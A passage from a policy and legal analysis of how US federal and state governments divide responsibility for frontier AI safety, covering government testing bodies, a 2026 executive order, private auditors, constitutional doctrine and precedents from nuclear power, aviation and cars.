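But the institute has also been disrupted, because a new government decided in the summer to disband DSIT and move its work to another department. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models.

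CAISI has been less stable. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the budget papers and the House draft use the old name. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

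Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could let politics shape or suppress the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and money. If the former officials' account is true, the center has little protection. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in statute.

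The federal government could use more resources to test a frontier model than CAISI's budget suggests, because the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories have far more staff, computing power and secret information. But their budgets are a poor measure of capacity for frontier testing, since most of their work is unrelated to it.

State bodies with frontier AI duties mostly do work other than testing models. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of serious incidents but is not required to test models. Its budget is therefore weak evidence of whether California could run a testing laboratory.

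### The June 2026 testing order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level, in consultation with other officials.

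Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare their defenses. The 30 days end when these partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

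BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft in May would have allowed a window of up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14. If Tarassenko is right that a generation of models lasts about four months, 30 days is about a quarter of a generation. Evaluators can do a lot in that time if they already have a range and a set of tasks, but they may not finish if they find an unfamiliar ability and need a new experiment.

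Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. CAISI's testing began under President Biden and also covers biological and chemical risks. The order's benchmarks deal only with hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not become a covered model.

It is hard to know what the NSA has tested because the order does not require anyone to publish the names of the models or the results. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not list state regulators as recipients. It does direct federal officials to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This treats states as potential victims of an attack but gives them no part in judging the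 models.

The order also rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. If the NSA found on the twentieth day that a model could disable a power grid, it could warn the developer and try to persuade it to wait, but the order would give it no power to stop the release.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps design the benchmarks and defend civilian networks, is also short of staff. According to MeriTalk, it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025 by the time the administration proposed cutting its budget by a further $707 million.

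### What a state could buy

California's state budget is roughly $300 billion a year. A laboratory funded at the $27 million that NIST requested for CAISI would cost the state about one cent of every $100 it spends, and the $100 million in the House draft would cost about three cents. Ball and Rozenshtein pointed to a $60 billion deficit, and a state in that position may well decide to spend the money elsewhere. That would be a choice about priorities, because $27 million is less than a twentieth of one percent of the deficit.

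The state might not have to pay. The House draft would let CAISI recover its costs through fees on the largest developers and on auditors, and a state could try something similar. A $100 million budget split among five companies would come to $20 million each.

Staff are scarcer than money, and government pay makes recruiting hard for Washington as well as the states. The House draft would let the Commerce Department pay CAISI's experts up to the Vice President's salary, which suggests that its drafters consider the ordinary federal scale too low. California has an advantage because many of the people it would want to hire already live there. The British institute shows that a government can recruit evaluators in large numbers, though it is part of a national government.

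Some states could therefore afford a testing laboratory, but most couldn't, and it would be wasteful if they all built one. Fifty laboratories the size of the one in NIST's request would cost $1.35 billion a year, and they would mostly run the same tests on the same models. They would also compete with each other and with the developers for a small number of specialists. Several states could share a laboratory, but a federal laboratory is an obvious way for all fifty to share one.

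### What a state could not buy

The federal government issues security clearances and already grants them to some state officials, for example in homeland security, so a state evaluator could in principle have one. Federal agencies would still decide who qualified and which secrets they could see. A state that had quarreled with the White House over AI could hardly rely on those agencies' help.

Lack of access to secret information would limit some of a state laboratory's tests much more than others. The laboratory would need no secret information to check how easily people get around a model's safeguards, or whether a model tries to escape from a closed network. It could run a useful cyber range, though it would not know how its results compared with the NSA's classified threshold. It would struggle most with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where the tests themselves may depend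 on classified facts and a published report could help an attacker.

Intelligence gathering is also federal work. A state can hire former intelligence officers, but it can't intercept a foreign military's communications to learn how that military uses AI, and it can't make a treaty with China to limit dangerous models. The federal government also controls exports of advanced chips, and both parties have criticized how it uses that power. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centers abroad.

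These are strong reasons for the federal government to lead on foreign threats, but they have less to do with testing. A state can test whether a model in San Francisco is able to break into a hospital's computers without a treaty or an export license.

Neither level of government has secured access to models by law. CAISI and the British institute both depend on developers' consent. Developers have reasons to cooperate with a national agency, which may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that they don't. They would have fewer reasons to voluntarily share a secret model with a state office, and might worry that giving another government access would make a leak more likely. A state could try to make access compulsory, which would raise legal questions but go further than the federal government has.

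### Private auditors

Defenders of state laws reply that a state doesn't need its own laboratory, because it can require developers to hire and pay private auditors, as SB 1047 would have done. An auditor can also serve several states at once. The House draft also relies on private auditors, who would check whether developers obey the Act and whether their safety measures are adequate. CAISI would license the auditors and review their findings.

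A private auditor needs only a company's records and some technical skill to check whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and acted on them. The objection that private auditors lack classified knowledge becomes serious if they have to decide whether those tests would detect help with a biological weapon. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its plan without knowing that the plan missed the most dangerous route.

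The federal government could fill part of this gap. Private contractors already hold security clearances for defense work, and federal officials could clear a few auditors or give them a tested set of tasks without explaining the intelligence behind it. A state could then require an audit in which a federal agency supplied the most sensitive part. The state could keep its rule, although this would still depend on federal cooperation.

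The other objection is that an auditor that a developer chooses and pays may go easy on it to keep the contract. With so few frontier developers, losing one client could be ruinous. The House draft would address this with conflict-of-interest requirements and licenses that CAISI could suspend or revoke. A state could write similar rules, and it could also choose the auditor itself and bill the developer, which would remove most of the incentive to please the company.

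A government laboratory has no clients, but it answers to political superiors. If the reports about CAISI and the White House are accurate, CAISI's staff may also have reasons to soften a finding about an important company. Having both an auditor and a government tester would help only if they faced different pressures, so a state-appointed auditor might be a useful check on a federal laboratory even if the laboratory knew more.

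### From federal resources to federal jurisdiction

Even if only the federal government can test frontier models, it doesn't follow that it alone should make the rules, though advocates of federal capacity often draw that conclusion. It would follow only if state rules required such testing or interfered with it, which varies by rule.

| What a state might require | What the state would need | Does it need federal secrets? |
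|---|---|---|
| A published safety plan | Staff who can compare the plan with the developer's conduct | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | An office to receive reports and investigators to follow them up | Usually not |
| An outside audit | Standards for auditors and protection against conflicts of interest | Only for some weapons risks |
| A test for help with biological weapons | Specialist staff and well-chosen tasks | Often |
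| No release above a set level of danger | A reliable test and a defensible threshold | Often, for weapons risks |

The capacity argument is strongest at the bottom of this table. A state that set its own threshold for biological danger without classified advice could easily get it wrong, and a developer might then have to withhold a useful model. Congress would have a good reason to reserve such thresholds to a federal agency with the necessary knowledge. But lawyers and a few technical advisers are enough for a state to enforce a duty to publish a safety plan.

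States can also use federal testing in their own rules. For instance, a state could require developers to disclose whether they had offered a model to CAISI before release, and its officials could enforce that rule without seeing any classified test results.

A better argument for limiting the states is that their rules might interfere with federal testing. Developers share models and internal documents with CAISI voluntarily, and they may stop if a state can use the material against them. The House draft would address this by barring federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a developer gave CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity.

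That is a much narrower remedy than barring state rules, but a developer might try to extend it by giving CAISI a document that a state also wanted and then arguing that the state could no longer use it. Congress could avoid this by protecting only what CAISI received or produced in its tests, and stating that states could still obtain the developer's own records through other channels.

Duplicate testing is also a problem, and it too has a narrow remedy. If ten states required the same biological test, Congress could make them all accept CAISI's result instead of demanding separate tests. The states would still decide what a developer must do after a bad result, which matters as long as federal testers can only advise.

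Congress could also take power from the states without supplying the federal resources that were meant to justify it. The House draft combines preemption of some state laws with the $100 million authorization for CAISI. If Congress passed such a bill, the limits on state law would apply even if appropriators gave CAISI only $10 million the next year. MeriTalk reports that the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, opposed the preemption as soon as the draft appeared.

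## What the Constitution and the courts allow each level to do

Congress would have a strong legal basis for passing a bill like the House draft. The Supreme Court reads Congress's power over interstate commerce to cover even local economic activity if it substantially affects the national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that Congress could forbid Californians to grow marijuana at home for medical use, even though state law allowed it, because home growing, taken together, affects the national market for the drug.

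Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce covers frontier models more clearly than it covers homegrown marijuana, which the Supreme Court let Congress regulate in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Developers buy chips and data across state lines and sell access in every state, and even a model that a company keeps for its own use is built with those purchases. The Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) because carrying a gun is not an economic activity, and in 2012 five justices said Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance. Neither limit helps a company that builds a commercial product, because that is an economic activity the company has chosen.

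The Constitution bars Congress from ordering a state legislature to pass a law or ordering state officials to run a federal program, a rule known as the anti-commandeering doctrine. Congress could not, for example, make California's Office of Emergency Services collect incident reports for CAISI, though it could offer to pay for the work. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because the law gave orders to states without regulating any private party.

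Hung argues that the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws strained the Tenth Amendment, which protects the states' reserved powers. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on AI models even when those laws did not conflict with a federal one. But in *Murphy*, the Court discussed a federal statute that stops states from regulating airline fares. Although the statute is worded as a command to the states, the Court treated it as valid because it in effect gives airlines a right to set fares free of state rules. Congress could similarly defend a moratorium as giving developers a temporary right to operate free of state AI rules. The Constitution probably does not require Congress to replace the state rules it removes.

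### State laws when Congress is silent

The Commerce Clause grants power only to Congress, but the Supreme Court has long held that it also implicitly limits the states, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly prevents protectionism. If Texas taxed models trained in California and exempted those trained in Texas, a court would almost certainly strike down the tax. Congress can waive this protection, so a federal AI statute could expressly permit state rules that a court would otherwise reject.

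State laws that treat local and outside companies alike face a more lenient test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona wanted a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The company had a packing plant just across the border in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new one. The Court ruled for the company and said that an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

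The most relevant recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but produce hardly any of it, so nearly all the farmers who had to change their barns lived in other states. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states, even if the law treats everyone alike.

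All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that in a connected national market "many (maybe most)" state laws have such effects. He explained that the older cases the producers relied on had struck down laws that favored local businesses. He left room for a narrower objection to laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it.

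The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the five disagreed on why. Three thought judges have no way to weigh the treatment of pigs against money. Four thought the producers had not described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Gorsuch and Justice Clarence Thomas held both views. The four dissenters would have let the claim proceed. Six of the nine justices would still let courts weigh burdens against benefits in a case like this, so the *Pike* test remains in force, although challengers seldom win under it.

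### A developer in another state

Suppose New York requires a developer in San Francisco to protect its model's weights in a particular way. The developer could argue that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Ohio, but a developer can't realistically train and guard a separate model for New York. New York's requirement would then in effect govern how the developer works in California.

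The developer could also cite a few cases in which the Court struck down even-handed state laws on trucks and trains. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required a kind of mudguard that would have made a truck illegal in Arkansas. *Bibb* would be a good precedent for the developer if two states demanded incompatible safeguards for the same model. It is less useful against laws that merely differ, since a developer can send one report within three days and another within fifteen.

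New York would answer that nobody forces the developer to do business there, and that the Court in *Ross* treated compliance with each state's laws as a normal consequence of selling in several states. It also would not matter much that nearly all the companies covered by the law are based outside New York. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court let Maryland ban oil refiners from running gas stations even though Maryland had no refiners of its own. Protecting residents from mass casualties is also a more conventional purpose for a state law than preventing cruelty to pigs on farms in other states, which was a purpose of the California law in *Ross*.

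New York has the better argument if its law covers only developers that offer their models to its residents. The developer has a stronger case if the law applies to any model that might affect a New Yorker, because the company could stop doing business in the state and still have to comply. Legislators have a reason to write the law that broadly, since a criminal could use stolen weights against New Yorkers even if the developer had never done business there.

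Courts are also unlikely to correct the spillovers that worry economists. Under *Pike*, a court compares a law's burden on interstate commerce with its *local* benefits. In the invented example of a state with few developers, residents gain $60 million from a wasteful precaution while people elsewhere pay $1.96 billion, about 33 times as much. A judge who could see those figures might well strike the law down, but nobody can estimate the benefit of a frontier safety rule that precisely, and three justices in *Ross* thought that judges should not try. The host state's precaution also looks weak under *Pike*, because it costs outsiders $1 billion and brings residents only $0.6 billion, although the nation as a whole gains $3 billion. Congress can count the benefits to everyone, so it is better placed than a court to distinguish the worthwhile precaution from the wasteful one.

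### What a government can make a developer publish

State frontier AI laws may be more vulnerable under the First Amendment than under the Commerce Clause. Laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Requiring a company to publish a document places little burden on interstate commerce, but it compels the company to speak, and the First Amendment gives some protection against compelled speech.

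Whether a disclosure rule survives a court challenge depends largely on how strictly the court examines it. Under rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, the rule needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate government aim. Intermediate scrutiny requires a closer fit with a more important aim. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Courts are most lenient when a rule requires a company to state plain facts about what it sells.

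xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing these standards in a suit against California's AB 2013. That law requires developers to post documentation about their training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets, as extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He faulted xAI for "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also cautioned that the company could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", in a passage that LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes. More specific evidence might therefore change the result.

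xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company wants strict scrutiny, that Bernal applied an intermediate standard, and that California wants rational-basis review. A broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the three frontier safety laws. The company also claims that AB 2013 destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague, but a win on either ground would probably matter less to other transparency laws. The judges seemed skeptical of the company at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. No decision had appeared by early December.

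The same court had just decided a climate disclosure case that may be a better guide to frontier laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes the 2–1 ruling of November 9 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The court let California require large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the company that bear on commercial decisions. It held that the state probably can't make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. It also ruled against a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk, because such reports involve predictions and subjective, potentially ideological judgments.

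By analogy, a duty to report the theft of a model's weights or to say which tests the company ran should be fairly safe, because it concerns facts about the developer's own operations. A duty to assess how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk report, because it requires a prediction on a disputed subject. A published safety framework falls in between, since it describes what the company plans to do but may also have to explain which risks the company takes seriously. California could reply that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. Its requirements might also be easier to defend if companies sent their risk assessments to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

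The business groups in the climate case at first also argued that the laws unduly burdened interstate commerce, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the trial court narrowed the case to the speech claim, on which the groups partly won. California's move from SB 1047 to a transparency law made a Commerce Clause challenge less promising and a speech challenge more promising. If a state instead required developers to guard their weights but not to publish anything, the Commerce Clause challenge would be the more promising one.

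The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If the courts decided that a state can't make a developer publish a prediction about catastrophic risk, a federal law with the same requirement would be open to the same challenge. A victory for xAI might therefore limit what either level of government can require, and it would be a poor argument for making disclosure rules federal.

### What a president can do without Congress

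The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War and held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. A president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers they have. An agency's rules can preempt state law only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject.

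Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, works within these limits. Citing "50 discordant" state standards, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directs several agencies to act against the most "onerous" state laws. It also directs two White House advisers to draft a statute that would preempt conflicting state laws, which would be unnecessary if the order could preempt those laws itself. Their proposal had to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, but the list of exemptions does not include frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast quotes Alan Butler's response that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

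By June 22, 2026, the agencies had done little of what the order called for, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), a commentary by a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom.

| Agency | Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days after the order | In place on January 9, 2026 |
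| Commerce Department | Publish a list of onerous state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Still outstanding on June 22 |
| Commerce Department | Issue a notice that denies some broadband money to states with such laws | March 11, 2026 | Still outstanding on June 22 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on June 22 |
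| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposal issued on July 1 |

The task force can challenge a state law in court but cannot suspend it. In the memo that created the task force, the Justice Department repeats the order's grounds for a challenge, including the claim that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. After *Ross*, that claim is hard to win against an even-handed law. Jung adds that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department would find it harder to sue without a company joining the suit.

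The broadband condition applies to the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays to extend high-speed internet. States on the Commerce list would lose access to the program's "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks. Congress may attach conditions to federal grants, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) they must be clear and relate to the purpose of the money, and an agency can't add conditions that Congress did not authorize. The order requires the department's notice to describe how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects, presumably to show that the condition relates to the program's purpose. But it is not obvious how requiring AI developers to publish safety plans makes it harder to build broadband networks. Federal agencies must also consider whether they could require states to stop enforcing AI laws as a condition of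 other discretionary grants. This kind of pressure may work even if a court would reject the condition, because a state that needs the money may not want to wait for a ruling.

The FCC's task is the most directly relevant to frontier safety, since a federal reporting standard could displace state requirements for incident reports and safety frameworks. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and no statute clearly gives it authority over AI developers. The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act", or to preempt a state's laws, until Congress grants it that power.

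### The FTC's proposed statement

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal may deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) applied this reasoning to Colorado's AI Act and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

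Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the FTC would be extending deception from what a company says about its product to how it designs a model. The proposed statement is guidance, so it would not bind a court. The FTC also weakens its own case for a conflict with state law by accepting that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. If an honest notice can satisfy both governments, it is not impossible to comply with both. The FTC would then have to persuade a court that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, which is a vaguer claim.

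The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Butler's group, told the commission in July that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is true of the commission's opinion, which can't displace state law by itself. But Section 5 is a federal statute, and if a state actually required companies to deceive their customers, a court could hold that the statute overrides the state's law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, agreed with EPIC about preemption and also raised a First Amendment objection. It said the policy would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate, and that the vague standard would let officials put informal pressure on developers.

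The statement has little to do with catastrophic risk. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) explains that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks would not raise issues for the FTC. A state law that required developers to stop a model from helping hackers would therefore be an unlikely target, and a law that required only a published safety plan would not change the model's outputs.

### Colorado and the rulings so far

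Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the only state law the executive order criticized by name. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to stop the law before it took effect on June 30. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes the company's claims, including compelled speech and vagueness. xAI, which has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, also made the commerce argument, saying the law covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company built or used it.

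The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Its complaint alleged that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, partly because the law exempted efforts to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument would not work against a frontier safety law, which does not classify people by race or sex.

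Jung counts the case as the task force's first win and says that the court "fully blocked" enforcement within days. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes only an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a preliminary injunction. The court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

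The lawsuit may have led Colorado to act sooner, but it can't be the whole explanation. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), and a working group he convened had published a proposed amendment three weeks before xAI sued. The order did not stop other states either. They were increasingly passing AI laws six months after Trump signed it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

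xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that produce fake nude images. A judge refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed.

As of early December 2026, there were no known court decisions on a frontier safety statute and no known lawsuits against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Developers may think these laws are valid, or that compliance costs too little to justify a public fight. They may also be waiting for the Ninth Circuit's decision in the training data case, which would help them predict how strictly a court is likely to review the publication requirements.

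## How earlier technologies were divided between states and nation

The Constitution gives Congress wide freedom to divide responsibility for the safety of frontier AI between the federal government and the states. Congress has done this for nuclear power, aircraft, cars and medicine, giving federal agencies control of some safety decisions and leaving other matters to the states. In some of these cases, but not all, it waited for states to gain experience before acting.

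| Technology | What Congress made federal | State experience by then | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Licensing and radiation safety, 1954 | None, because reactors had been a federal monopoly | Decisions about cost and the need for power; damages claims |
| Aircraft safety | Certification of pilots and aircraft, 1926; one agency for the whole airspace, 1958 | A few state flying laws, from 1911 | Accident liability |
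| Airline business | Fares, routes and services, 1978 | Decades of state control over flights within one state | Accident liability; airport zoning |
| Car safety | Design standards, 1966 | Decades of rules on brakes, lights and other equipment | Accident liability; traffic law |
| Car emissions | Standards, 1965; preemption, 1967 | About ten years in California | Stricter standards for California, which other states may copy |
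| Prescription drugs | Safety review before sale, 1938 | State drug laws and injury suits | Most claims over brand-name drugs |
| Medical devices | Approval before sale for the riskiest, 1976 | A California approval law from 1970 and thousands of injury claims | Claims that match federal requirements |

### Nuclear power

Of these earlier technologies, nuclear power is probably the most like frontier AI, because its worst accidents are rare and much of the early knowledge was secret. Congress first let private companies build reactors, under federal license, in 1954. It had no state rules to learn from, but federal scientists had been running reactors since the Second World War. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in 1975. It keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025),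 a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

States could not regulate radiation safety, but in 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste. Utilities challenged the ban, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* explains that the justices did so because they accepted that the ban's purpose was economic. A plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down, and its customers would bear the cost. The same ban would probably have failed if the legislature had given radiation danger as its reason. If Congress reserved frontier AI safety to a federal agency, states could similarly defend a safety rule as consumer protection, and courts would have to decide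 whether to accept that explanation.

The Court was even more favorable to damages claims. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel, and in November 1974 plutonium contaminated her and her apartment. She died in a car crash days later, and her estate sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee. According to a court opinion on Occidental College's website, the jury awarded $505,000 for injury and property damage and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. An appeals court rejected the $10 million because it thought punishing a plant under state law competed with federal regulation.

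In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found that Congress had assumed, when it wrote the nuclear laws, that injured people could sue under state law. The decision is hard to reconcile with exclusive federal control of safety, since a manager who fears a $10 million verdict has much the same reason to change procedures as one who fears a state inspector. The majority accepted this tension because it thought Congress had accepted it.

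State juries now have less power over nuclear cases than *Silkwood* suggests. In 1988 Congress made suits over nuclear accidents federal cases, although courts still apply state law unless it conflicts with the federal statute. Several appeals courts have since held that federal radiation limits define how careful an operator has to be, so a jury there can't find the operator negligent for a release within the limits.

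Employment claims also survived. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a laboratory technician said the company had retaliated against her for reporting safety violations. The U.S. Supreme Court let her sue for emotional distress, partly because the state law she relied on was not motivated by nuclear safety. State laws that protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies would be harder to defend under that test because their purpose is safety.

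Congress limited the nuclear power industry's liability before the industry had much of a safety record. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant started up. A federal study that year had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, far more than insurers would cover.

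The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025. Plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A court can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent. The total is a little over $16 billion. Above that, Congress has promised only to consider further relief.

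If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay $500 million, and reactor owners would owe $100 million for each reactor they had anywhere in the country. A $20 billion accident would use up the whole fund and leave about $3.7 billion for Congress to consider. The cap gives owners less reason to prevent the very worst accidents, but the shared payments give every owner a reason to worry about badly run plants elsewhere. The insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, so the shared payments have never really been tested.

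The Price-Anderson Act is the best precedent for limiting liability early, and some scholars would adapt it to AI. But Congress initially passed the act for only ten years. It has since renewed it several times, and it required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or modify it. The current version runs until the end of 2065.

### Aircraft and airlines

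The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. Congress created the agency in 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that were flying under separate rules. States can't require their own design approvals, which would be unworkable for a plane that lands in several states a day.

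The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, and it barred states from enforcing laws related to "rates, routes, or services". The experience of California and Texas helped persuade Congress. Airlines that flew only within either state were outside the federal fare system and charged about half as much as interstate airlines for trips of similar length. The states worked as the policy laboratories Justice Brandeis had described in this case because anybody could compare the fares.

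The 1978 act did not end lawsuits over crashes. Federal law still requires airlines to carry insurance for deaths and injuries, which would make little sense if victims couldn't sue. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, although the FAA had certified the design. Victims' families sued Boeing, which accepted liability for compensating those who lost relatives in the second crash. Had certification barred such claims, the families would have borne the losses from the regulator's mistake.

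Congress has sometimes limited accident claims directly. A 1994 law bars most suits against the makers of small planes more than 18 years after a plane is delivered, but manufacturers remain liable for newer planes.

The phrase "rates, routes, or services" also covers more than it seems to. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the act stopped states from enforcing their own guidelines against deceptive fare advertisements, because the guidelines related to rates. A preemption clause for AI that covered every law "related to" model development might similarly displace consumer laws that few legislators had considered.

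### Cars and the California waiver

Congress was more explicit about car safety. Under a 1966 act, when a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, states may enforce only an identical standard for that aspect. Under the act's savings clause, a company that meets the federal standard may still be liable under common law, the judge-made law that includes most tort law.

That clause has not saved every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that it should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints, partly to let the public get used to them gradually. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a verdict for her would obstruct this plan. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a claim over a type of seatbelt proceed because preserving the manufacturer's choice had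 not been an important federal aim. A federal AI agency that lets developers choose among safeguards could avoid this kind of dispute by stating whether state juries may hold developers liable for their choice.

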